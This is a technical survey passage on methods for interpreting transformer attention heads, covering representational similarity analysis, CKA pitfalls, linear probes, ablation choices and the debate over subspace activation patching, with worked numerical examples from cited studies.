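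Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When they weakened the name movers in steps of 25%, the backups' average output length rose almost linearly, to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its original value. The backups also contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, so they were not fully dormant. However, averaging over eight heads and many prompts could hide abrupt changes that happen at different points, so curves for single heads on single prompts would be more informative.

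If the linear account is right, "backup" may describe how a head responds to ablation rather than a separate role in the circuit. Comparing a head's similarity matrix before and after removing the name movers would help settle this. Its cosine similarities should stay the same if the head only writes the same content more strongly, and change if it writes new content.

### Reuse of heads across tasks

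One head can also do the same job in several tasks. Merullo and colleagues compared the IOI circuit in GPT2-Medium with the circuit for a task that lists coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. They kept the 2% most important heads at each stage of patching, which gave circuits of 29 and 28 heads out of the model's 384. The circuits share 25 heads, while two random sets of those sizes would share only about two.

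The shared heads include those that detect a repetition and those that copy the answer. The tasks differ in how the model chooses what to copy. In IOI, three inhibition heads and a negative mover steer the model away from the repeated name. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads collect information about the object in the question and direct the copying heads towards its colour. Blocking these heads' attention to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by guessing among the three colours.

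Merullo and colleagues then made the three inhibition heads and the negative mover act in the colour task as they do in IOI. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the copying heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap alone, because a model could use the same heads for different purposes in the two tasks.

RSA can't directly compare a head's similarity matrices from these two tasks, because their rows stand for different prompts. A researcher could instead test both matrices against the same prediction, such as high similarity between prompts where the head copies the same word. Another option is to pair each name in one task with a colour in the other, so that the rows correspond. A copying head should then group the prompts by answer in both tasks.

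## What a matching similarity matrix does not show

Even when a head's similarity matrix fits a prediction closely and passes a permutation test, the conclusion about the head can be wrong. A low score can also mislead, because the head may encode the information in a form that barely affects the similarities. Adding more prompts of the same kind or correcting for the number of heads fixes neither problem.

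### Different features with the same distances

Two systems that respond to different features can have nearly the same similarity matrix. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a mimic effect. Its simplest simulation uses 100 points in a plane, in two clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The similarity of two points depends on the distance between them in one system and on the angle between them in the other. The cluster centres are 9.9 apart and have a cosine of only 0.25, so both systems separate the clusters, and the two systems' matrices correlate highly.

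The researchers then moved the clusters to (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centres are still 9.9 apart, but they now lie in the same direction from the origin, with a cosine of 1. The angle-based system no longer separates them, and the correlation between the matrices is low, although neither system has changed. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the chosen inputs a modulation effect.

Trained networks can show both effects. The researchers trained one image classifier on photographs from ten categories and others on copies with one added pixel, whose position revealed the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the first network's distances between categories. The other networks classified images perfectly with the pixel and were near chance without it. Yet on images with the pixel, their RSA score with the first network was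 about as high as the score between two networks trained on the unmodified photographs. The score was low on images without the pixel, and it was also much lower when the pixel positions didn't follow the category distances.

The same trick worked with recordings from monkey visual cortex, using a small patch instead of a pixel. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as networks trained on ordinary images.

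In both experiments, the researchers fitted the positions to the matrix they wanted to match, and such a fit would be an odd coincidence in real data. Their last experiment required much less of a coincidence. It used six categories with a natural hierarchy, and the researchers placed the pixels by hand to follow it, with those for animate things close together and those for faces closer still. Networks trained with these pixels matched human brain recordings as well as normally trained networks did, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse. Many real features follow such a hierarchy. For example, dogs resemble cats in shape, colour and texture more than they resemble aeroplanes. A confound could therefore explain published matches between networks and brains, but Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that this has happened.

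RSA's proponents don't appear to have published a direct reply. Kriegeskorte and others had already argued that it is useful to ignore how a code is spread over individual neurons. Dujmović and colleagues agree, but object that RSA also ignores which features of the stimulus produce the code. One could answer that representing the world just means having the right pattern of similarities, so two systems with matching matrices do represent it alike. The modulation effect is a problem for this defence, because the match can disappear when the images change.

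Dujmović and colleagues criticize the use of RSA to compare two complex systems, but recommend it for testing matrices built from explicit hypotheses, which is how most work on attention heads uses it. The risk of a misleading match is greater when a researcher compares a head with another head or with a brain. In the EEG comparison by Pinier and colleagues, for example, several properties of the eight patterns, such as the number of repetitions or the position of the odd symbol, might produce similar distances. If a match depends on one of these properties, it should weaken in a second set of patterns where that property varies independently.

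### Strong features hide weak ones

Suppose that a head's output is the sum of a token part of length 10 and a variable part of length 1, and that the parts for different tokens and different variables are all perpendicular. The squared length of each output is 100 + 1 = 101, so the cosines are:

| | Same variable | Different variable |
|---|---|---|
| Same token | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Different token | 0.01 | 0.00 |

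If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is added to each of the head's 128 numbers, the cosines between outputs for different tokens vary by about 0.03, three times the difference that the variable makes. With the 160 prompts of the abstract-rule task, the Spearman score for the variable would be about 0.12, far below its ceiling of 0.87. The Pearson score would be about −0.01, because the 80 pairs with the same answer token have by far the highest similarities and none of them shares a variable.

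A linear decoder could still read the variable almost perfectly. Suppose variable A adds 1 to the head's first number, variable B adds 1 to its second, and the token part uses only the other numbers. The first number minus the second is then about 1 for A and −1 for B, and the noise reverses the sign in only 0.2% of prompts. The decoder that Yang and colleagues tested on new tokens could find a component like this. The noise hardly affects this difference because it uses only two of the head's 128 numbers, while the cosine includes the noise from all of them.

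Trained networks can have the same kind of imbalance even when both features are equally useful. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes small networks trained to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

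*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. If the remaining variance didn't affect the similarities, the Pearson scores would be about 0.995 for the easy feature and 0.10 for the hard one. A researcher looking at those scores would probably conclude that the network had barely learned the hard feature.

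The 2024 experiments also tested whether the network used both signals. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations with and without a feature, then added a multiple of this difference to the activations. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature for every input without changing its answer about the other. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations. The hard feature therefore mattered just as much to the network's answers, although it accounted for less of the variance. When the researchers simplified the activations by keeping only the two principal components with the most variance, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

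Comparisons between networks had the same problem. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone. Some networks trained on the same hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy features. The results were similar with Euclidean distance and cosine. If attention heads behave this way, two heads that compute the same hard feature may not fall in the same cluster.

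Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A hard feature can also have several different representations, which a single yes-or-no label doesn't capture. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every combination of its four inputs.

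This matters for abstract rules because the difference between ABA and ABB depends on whether two tokens match. In a related experiment with pictures of three objects, networks represented the colour or shape of one object more strongly than whether the other two matched. RSA may therefore understate how well a head encodes a relation compared with a token. However, this difference mostly disappeared by the last layer before the output, and the usual pattern was reversed in other experiments. Some vision networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. So there is no standard correction. The researchers also used small networks on artificial tasks and measured whole layers instead of single heads.

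### Different scores for the same computation

Two networks can compute the same function with entirely different similarity matrices. A simple case is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Lampinen and colleagues point out two ways to compute it, which correspond to the following pairs of units:

| True inputs | Network 1: "at least one", "both" | Network 2: "only the first", "only the second" |
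|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| First | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Network 1 gets the answer by subtracting its second unit from its first, and network 2 by adding its units. In network 1, the two cases where XOR is true have identical activations, and the two where it is false are the furthest apart. In network 2, the two false cases have identical activations, and the two true cases are the furthest apart. The correlation between the two networks' squared distances is therefore −1, the lowest possible, although the networks give the same answer as each other for every input.

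The matrix can change even when every unit keeps the same kind of response. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four units that respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. If the four test directions match the preferred directions, each activates a single unit, and the dot product of any two different responses is 0. If all the preferred directions rotate by 45 degrees, each test direction activates two units equally, and neighbouring test directions have a dot product of 0.5. A linear readout recovers the direction perfectly in both cases. But in the first case all the off-diagonal entries are equal, so a researcher couldn't compute an RSA score. A head that represents something cyclic, such as the day of the week, might have the same problem.

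Much of the research on this issue concerns centred kernel alignment (CKA). Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took two copies of the same activations and moved some of the vectors in one copy by a distance $c$ in a fixed direction. Let $\rho$ be the share of vectors that stay in place, $\bar x_S$ their average, and $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ the average squared length of all the vectors, after centring. As $c$ grows,

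$$\mathrm{CKA} \;\to\; \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar x_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

Here $D$ is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use. Suppose one vector out of 1,000 moves far from the rest. The formula gives the same limit as if the other 999 had moved away from it, so $\rho$ can be 0.001. If this vector's original squared length was average and $D$ is 25, CKA falls to about 0.001 × 1 × 5 = 0.005, although the other 999 vectors are the same in both copies. With Spearman's correlation and uncentred cosines, the same outlier would affect only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%, so the score would hardly change.

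In a more realistic case, a linear classifier separates two groups of vectors. Davari and colleagues show that one group can move any distance in a direction the classifier doesn't use, and the same classifier will still separate the groups with the same margin. If the groups are equal in size, the original difference between them accounts for 5% of the variance and $D$ is 25, CKA falls towards 1 × 0.05 × √25 = 0.25 as the distance grows. Any later layer that doesn't read from that direction is unaffected. Davari and colleagues also developed an optimisation procedure that can make CKA high or low while barely changing how a network behaves.

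CKA can also stay almost constant when something important changes. Ding and others (2021), cited by Davari and colleagues, removed low-variance components from a network's activations. This significantly reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on the activations but hardly changed CKA. The head with a token part of length 10 shows why. Without noise, deleting its variable part leaves a CKA of 0.999 with the original outputs over the 160 prompts, yet the head can no longer distinguish A from B. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to compare a model's activations with and without a system prompt, explains more generally that the drop in CKA from a small change depends on the square of the change's size, so halving the change reduces the drop to about a quarter.

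*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) also shows that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can push CKA towards zero for two systems that compute the same function. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can rank all distances in the same order and still fail a CKA criterion, because CKA also depends on the sizes of the distances. Spearman's correlation avoids this last problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA, which removes the inflation caused by the diagonal but is still sensitive to outliers.

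CKA still carries some information about behaviour. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reset single layers of trained networks to either their initial weights or new random ones. CKA could distinguish the two kinds of reset, but it predicted the damaged networks' accuracy less well than two other measures of the change. Broader comparisons of similarity measures may not apply to attention heads. *ReSi* (2024), for example, compares 24 measures on six tests, but uses only each network's last layer.

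When comparing heads, one can check for outliers with little compute by leaving out each prompt in turn and recomputing the score. A large change suggests that the omitted prompt is an outlier. Reporting a rank-based RSA score beside CKA also helps, since a big gap between them suggests that a few large outputs dominate the CKA value.

### Finding a weak signal in a subspace

If a strong feature hides a weak one, a researcher can remove the strong feature before computing similarities. In the abstract-rule prompts, each answer token appears once with variable A and once with B. Subtracting the average of the head's two outputs for a token from each output cancels the token's contribution and leaves half of the difference between the variables. In the noisy example above, this would raise the Spearman score for the variable from 0.12 to about 0.80. After the subtraction, the two outputs for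 a token are exact opposites whatever the head encodes, so only pairs with different tokens test the hypothesis.

After this subtraction, a high score shows that the variable is present but not that it is prominent, because even a tiny consistent difference can dominate once the larger ones are removed. A report should therefore give the scores from before and after the subtraction.

Another option is to measure only what a later head could read. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) warns that later brain regions may not have access to the whole pattern that researchers record. In a transformer, we know the weights that determine this access. If a later head's query matrix is $W_Q$, and we ignore normalisation, the similarity of two outputs $h_a$ and $h_b$ in the subspace it reads is based on

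$$(W_Q h_a)\cdot(W_Q h_b) = h_a^\top W_Q^\top W_Q\, h_b$$

A query matrix that removes the token part and keeps the variable part would make the variable obvious in this similarity matrix. The same calculation works for a later head's keys and values. It would be especially useful for studying symbol abstraction heads, since Yang and colleagues propose that symbolic induction heads read the variable from the outputs of symbol abstraction heads.

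### RSA and linear probes

A linear probe (or linear decoder, like the one for variables A and B) can ignore the directions it doesn't need, so it is better than an RSA score at finding weak information. However, it needs labels and can fit noise. A linear classifier on 128 numbers can perfectly separate almost any random labelling of 160 prompts, so a probe's accuracy on its training prompts means very little. The test prompts should contain new tokens, and a second probe trained on shuffled labels should perform at chance.

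Even if a probe predicts a feature accurately on new inputs, the model may not have learned that feature. Lampinen and colleagues could decode their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, because the random weights preserved enough of the input. Training the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model would show whether the feature can be decoded before the model is trained.

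RSA shows which distinctions dominate the outputs, and these can affect what a model does next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. A probe that decodes both features perfectly would not reveal this preference.

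Defenders of RSA can also point out that the similarity matrix contains more information than the score. According to Schütt and colleagues, a linear decoder shows a single projection of the representation, while the full distance matrix captures the information available in any linear projection, provided that the noise is equal in all directions. In the head with a strong token part, the matrix of dot products still contains the variable, and a researcher could train a probe using only those dot products. Most of the information loss happens when a correlation reduces the matrix to one number.

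It is therefore useful to run both RSA and a probe. A low RSA score with an accurate probe suggests that the head carries the information weakly, as in the example with the token part. Conversely, a head that represents each concept separately in every format can still get a fairly high concept score, but a probe trained on one format would fail on another. In that case, the probe is the better guide to whether the representation is abstract.

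Both methods still depend on the researcher guessing which feature to look for, and a feature may have no simple form at all. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The results are correct, but neither cosine similarity nor a linear probe would reveal the numbers. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason to expect trained networks to use simpler representations. Interventions don't fully solve the problem either, because researchers usually use the same tools to choose what to change, and a strong intervention on one feature can hide the contribution of others.

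## Checking a head's role by intervening on the model

A good RSA score supports only the part of a claim about a head's role that concerns what the head writes. Different kinds of intervention can each test one of the other parts: where the information came from, whether later components use it, and whether the model needs it.

### What each intervention tests

| Intervention | Question it answers | What it adds to an RSA score |
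|---|---|---|
| Restore a clean activation in a corrupted run | Can the head's output bring back a behaviour that the prompt no longer supports? | Whether the head can influence the answer by itself |
| Remove the head from an intact run | Does the model do worse without the head? | Whether the model needs the head |
| Exchange activations between prompts that differ in one variable | Does the answer change as if the variable had changed? | Whether the model uses that variable and not something else in the output |
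| Add a vector to the residual stream | Does a signal in this direction push the answer? | Whether later components respond to the direction at all |

Steering gives the weakest evidence about a role because the researcher chooses the strength of the vector. Opiełka and colleagues multiplied theirs by 10 or 15, and Wessel by 25. A model that responds to such a strong signal may not respond to the head's ordinary output.

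Exchanging activations is the closest counterpart to RSA because both start from a hypothesis about one variable. Yang and colleagues made such exchanges when they patched activations between ABA and ABB prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues use it to measure how well a simple algorithm describes a network. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers often estimate it from random inputs because testing every input is impractical. Exchanging a single head's activations seldom changes the answer, so the shift in logits is worth reporting too.

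### Four possible outcomes

An RSA score and an intervention on the same head can agree or disagree. Each of the four outcomes has more than one explanation:

| Fits the predicted matrix? | Changes the model's output? | Possible explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the predicted information, or it uses something else in the same output | Exchange outputs between prompts that differ only in the predicted information, then between prompts that differ only in other ways |
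| Yes | No | No later component reads the information, other heads also supply it, or the performance measure had no room to fall | Remove the head together with others that have similar matrices, using a task the model does well |
| No | Yes | A stronger feature hides the information, the head carries different information, or it adds a constant that the model relies on | Replace the output with its average; if the effect remains, train a decoder for the predicted information |
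| No | No | The head plays no part, the researcher chose the wrong position, or the head matters only when others fail | Repeat the tests at other positions and after removing the main heads |

A high RSA score and damage from removing a head don't show that the same information is responsible for both. Suppose a head writes both the next variable and the words of the finished examples. The variable could produce the high RSA score, while losing the words could cause the damage. Testing this requires an exchange that changes either the variable or the words and keeps the other fixed.

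### Patching first or describing first

Yang and colleagues patched the model before describing what its heads represent, and Opiełka and colleagues did the reverse. Describing first resembles a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls "what-then-where", in which researchers propose an algorithm and then search the network for its variables.

Starting with patching can miss information that several heads carry together. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for such information in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). They tested for whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. They used distributed alignment search, which learns the direction in an activation for which swapping values between inputs best changes the answer as predicted.

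In layer 8 (counting from zero), the combined output of the attention heads gave an interchange accuracy of about 48%, but each head alone gave 0%. Heads 6 and 10 mattered most when the researchers left out one head at a time, but together they reached less than 20%. Wang and colleagues had already identified both heads in a study that measured logits, so the choice of measure also affects the results of patching.

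Describing heads first, by contrast, misses any head that drives the answer with a weak signal or for an unexpected reason, because that head won't fit the predicted matrix.

Whether researchers start with similarity analysis or intervention, the way they select heads guarantees part of the later results. The second measurement should therefore use new prompts and include unselected heads from the same layers. Opiełka and colleagues avoided having to choose an order by scoring every head both ways.

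### Recomputing similarities after an intervention

A researcher can test whether a head gets its information from an earlier head by intervening on the earlier one and recomputing the later head's similarity matrix. If the later head does depend on the earlier one, the predicted structure should disappear. One such test removed repetition heads and then examined concept heads, where the structure survived.

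If removing an earlier head eliminates the similarity structure in a later one, the removal may simply have damaged the later head's input. Removing other heads from the same layers is a useful control. Exchanging information instead of removing it is a more informative test, because the hypothesis then predicts a new similarity matrix, not just a worse fit to the old one.

To test whether symbolic induction heads read the variable that symbol abstraction heads write, a researcher can replace the symbol abstraction heads' outputs at the third items of an ABA prompt with those from the matching ABB prompt. If the symbolic induction heads do read that variable, they should then write B instead of A.

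Patching every prompt this way would be useless for RSA. It would swap every A and B, so prompts that shared a variable before would still share one, and the predicted matrix would stay the same. The researcher should instead patch a random half of the ABA prompts and a random half of the ABB prompts.

With 160 prompts, this makes four groups of 40, one for each combination of original and patched variable. The matrices for "same original variable" and "same patched variable" correlate at only −0.006, so their scores clearly separate the possible outcomes. For a later head that scored 0.69 before the patch, they would be:

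| What the patch does | Score for original variable | Score for patched variable |
|---|---|---|
| Changes all of the later head's variable information | about 0 | 0.69 |
| Changes none of it | 0.69 | about 0 |
| Only damages the later head's output | low | low |

Intermediate values for both scores would suggest that the later head also gets the variable from other components, such as perceptrons.

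The earlier head could affect either where the later head attends or the content it reads there. Fixing the later head's attention pattern to its pattern from the unpatched run distinguishes these two effects. If the later head's matrix still follows the patched variables, the earlier head changes the content that the later head reads. Other components between the two heads could relay that content, so the test doesn't prove a direct connection.

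### Heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined whether common evidence for a head's role supports the stronger claim that the head's output would carry the same computation into another prompt. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Mistral) and 25 prompts for each of five kinds of question: arithmetic, number comparison, digits, dates and clock times.

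The design has four tests:

1. Necessity: set a head's output to zero at every token and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. Subtract the largest fall on any other kind of question, so that heads with broad effects rank lower. Keep the top five heads.
2. Decodability: classify activations by which class average they are closest to, and check whether this recovers the kind of question or the operation.
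3. Reversal: remove the head everywhere, then restore its clean output at either the prompt's tokens or the answer's tokens, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Transfer: take the head's output from a prompt that asks for a different operation, such as addition instead of subtraction, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

Necessity and decodability were common. Of 18 combinations of model and question type, including a control on factual recall, 13 had a top-five set of heads that clearly affected its own question type most. A classifier identified the question type from these heads' outputs with 76 to 93% accuracy. But Quirke found that the outputs of random heads from the same layers separated the question types at least as well, so this information was common in those layers and not specific to the selected heads.

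The table gives the results for six heads that the model needed mainly while processing the prompt. Transfer is the change in the log-probability of the answer to the other prompt's question. The repair figures for Qwen and Mistral come from restoring only the second half of the prompt.

| Model and questions | Head | Repaired at prompt | Repaired at answer | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | layer 0, head 0 | 82% | 6% | +1.209 |
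| Llama, digits | layer 0, head 5 | 100% | −2% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | layer 8, head 11 | 90% | 21% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −2% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 102% | −2% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | layer 8, head 1 | 95% | 0% | +0.126 |

Removing the Qwen head's top-five set reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5. Moving the head's output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But in a control where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target, the increase was 1.338, so the output carried something about the source prompt in general rather than about addition in particular.

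This is plausible for a head in layer 0, which reads token vectors before any other component has added to them. The Mistral comparison head had the same problem. Its control moved the balance between the two answers slightly more than the real patch did.

Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a transferable signal when one existed. A function vector raised Qwen's success rate on underspecified prompts from 27% to 80%, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite operation. Quirke then trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract. One developed a compact signal for the operation in the residual stream. Adding that signal raised how often the model gave the other operation's answer from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best control. The other two models formed no strong signal, so Quirke couldn't use them to test the method.

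No check confirmed that the method would detect a transferable signal in a single head of a large model when the signal has to overcome an explicit instruction. The failed transfers therefore don't rule out heads that carry such a signal. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation.

A further experiment tested Qwen's residual stream on problems such as $(a + b) \times c$. The vector that distinguished addition from subtraction was easy to decode, but adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%. For the multiplication problems, the vector barely changed the output one of the two ways, which weakens that half of the result.

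Quirke's results matter for how researchers name heads. The name "addition head" implies that the head's output means addition wherever it appears, which the first three tests can't show. "A head that the model needs while reading time questions" describes the evidence more accurately. For some heads, the damage could only be repaired at the answer. Head 12 in layer 23 of Qwen, for example, supported arithmetic answers, but further tests showed that its effect wasn't specific to arithmetic.

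The abstract-rule circuit has better evidence of transfer, because Yang and colleagues' patches controlled for the answer and Wessel's worked between prompts that shared no words. But when Yang and colleagues patched single heads, the answer usually didn't change, which would not satisfy Quirke's criterion. Wessel changed answers by patching groups of heads, mostly in prompts where the model was unsure of the rule.

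### A five-stage method

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) proposes a routine for deciding when a description of a model's activations deserves a causal claim:

1. Before collecting data, write down the hypothesis and what would count as success or failure.
2. Extract candidate features from the activations.
3. Intervene on the candidates to see whether they affect the output.
4. Repeat the tests with new words, new names and a new sentence structure.
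5. Measure how well the result works in a practical application, including its errors and their costs.

An RSA score belongs in stage 2 of this method, so a head that fits a predicted matrix is only a candidate. Munigety demonstrates the method on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, where patching only head 9 in layer 9 restored the entire preference for the right name.

The candidate features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. Each of the 16 names had a feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer. Removing a name's feature lowered the right name's margin, which was about 3.7 logits, by less than one logit. With 15 such features removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. So the features contribute to the answer, but the model doesn't depend on them.

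Munigety also reports that more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. The evidence is weak, since it comes from only ten features and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Still, it does not support ranking candidates by selectivity alone, and the same caution applies to ranking heads by RSA score.

In the robustness stage, patching head 9 still restored 96% of the preference with a new sentence structure. The features also stayed active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42. A representation can therefore persist in a new format but have less effect on the answer, so both the RSA measurement and the intervention need to be repeated in each format.

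In the last stage, Munigety used the features to flag replies addressed to the wrong person, and estimated that this would cut the cost of errors by 99%. That figure depends on assumed error rates and costs, and on the features detecting names almost perfectly. Features can detect names well even if the model doesn't use them, so this result adds little support to a claim about their role.

### Activations the model never produces

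Interventions can mislead by putting the model in a state that no prompt would cause. Suppose two numbers in a head's output are always equal, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Replacing the first number in (1, 1) with the first number in (−1, −1) gives (−1, 1), and later components may respond in ways unrelated to normal processing. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that replacing single coordinates will eventually produce such activations in most cases, and finds that three widely used intervention methods produce them.

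Replacing a head's whole output with its output on another prompt avoids this mixture within the head. But the residual stream then combines that output with the other heads' outputs on the original prompt, and this combination may be new to the model. Using prompts that differ in only one variable keeps the mismatch small.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting models that score responses, includes a check for unusual activations. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average, allowing for the normal variation in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance $D$), and flags the activation if $D$ exceeds 2. It then classifies the patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs.

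For a head with 128 numbers, this threshold is much too low. If the activations follow a normal distribution, $D$ is typically about $\sqrt{128}$, or 11.3, even for activations from ordinary prompts. A more sensible threshold would be one that only 1% of new, unpatched activations exceed. A patch that changes the right variable should also have a large effect, so a large effect isn't evidence of a false result either. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds test cases where researchers know which interventions are misleading, so they can measure how well such checks work.

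### Zero and mean ablation

A head's output on prompt $x$ is the sum of its average and a part that varies:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, setting a head's output to zero removes both the constant $\mu$ and the varying part $\delta(x)$, while replacing the output with its average removes only $\delta(x)$. Zeroing can therefore make a head look important only because later layers depend on $\mu$. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), replacing the outputs of all first-layer heads with their averages raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so their varying parts contributed very little.

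Mean ablation matches RSA better because a similarity matrix of centred outputs depends only on $\delta(x)$. Replacing the head's output with its average over equal numbers of ABA and ABB prompts removes the information about the next variable. But if the average covers only ABA prompts, the replacement output still writes "A", so the head would look unnecessary on ABA prompts even if the model relied on it.

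*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares further options, such as replacing the head's output with its output from a random prompt (resampling) or with the constant that harms the model least. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that the least damaging method depended on the model and setting, although resampling usually did the most harm.

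The choice of ablation method can also change the circuit. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needed more components when those outside it were zeroed. *Thinking Sparks!* used zeroing anyway, because the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head, as tested by removing it completely.

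A programming mistake can affect the results more than the choice of method. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines code that tries to remove a head by zeroing a slice of the vector after the output projection. The projection mixes the outputs of all the heads, so no slice of the resulting vector belongs to a single head. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with the effects of zeroing before the projection, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

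The correct version gave nearly the same ranking of 144 heads on two separate sets of prompts (rank correlation 0.974). The top five heads also had a larger effect than matched control groups (p = 0.001, from 1,000 draws).

### The dispute over subspace patching

Some researchers patch a single direction within an activation instead of a whole component, hoping to isolate one variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change the model's answer through a pathway it doesn't normally use.

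Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$. It has three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second would affect it if changed, but it is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

If we now run the network on 1 and patch in the activation for 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5. The network appears to store $x$ along this direction, but the patch used the difference in the first unit to activate the second. RSA wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the values along this direction vary with $x$. A matching similarity matrix and a successful patch can therefore still suggest the wrong mechanism, even together.

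Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the IOI task, they patched information about the order of the names, aiming to make the model prefer the repeated name. The table shows how much this reduced the margin between the names (above 100%, the preference reverses) and how often the answer changed:

| What they patched after the heads in layer 8 | Reduction in margin | Answers changed |
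|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Perceptron, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the perceptron, removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole activation has no useful effect. In the residual stream, all three patches work, which suggests that the model stores the name order there.

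Wu and colleagues object to calling the perceptron result an illusion. They see it as a fact about how the network represents information, and they take an accuracy of 4% to mean only that the search found no relevant structure. They also warn that a large proportional reduction in margin may not affect behaviour. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin halves but the answer stays the same. However, the margin in that example is unusually small. The average margin in GPT-2 was about 3.5 logits, so a reduction of nearly half is a substantial effect even if it rarely changes the answer.

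They also apply the test to the third hidden unit of the copying network, which does carry the signal. When they remove the part of that direction that can't affect the output, the patched network gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject a correct answer. But Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining direction to length 1 before patching. Rescaling brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the problem worse. The direction $(1, 1, 0)$ then passes as well, so this network is too simple for judging the test.

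The two sides later moved closer. The published version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), lists Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as a co-author and attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches". A claim about a head's role concerns what the model does on ordinary prompts, so a pathway that appears only during a patch shouldn't count as support.

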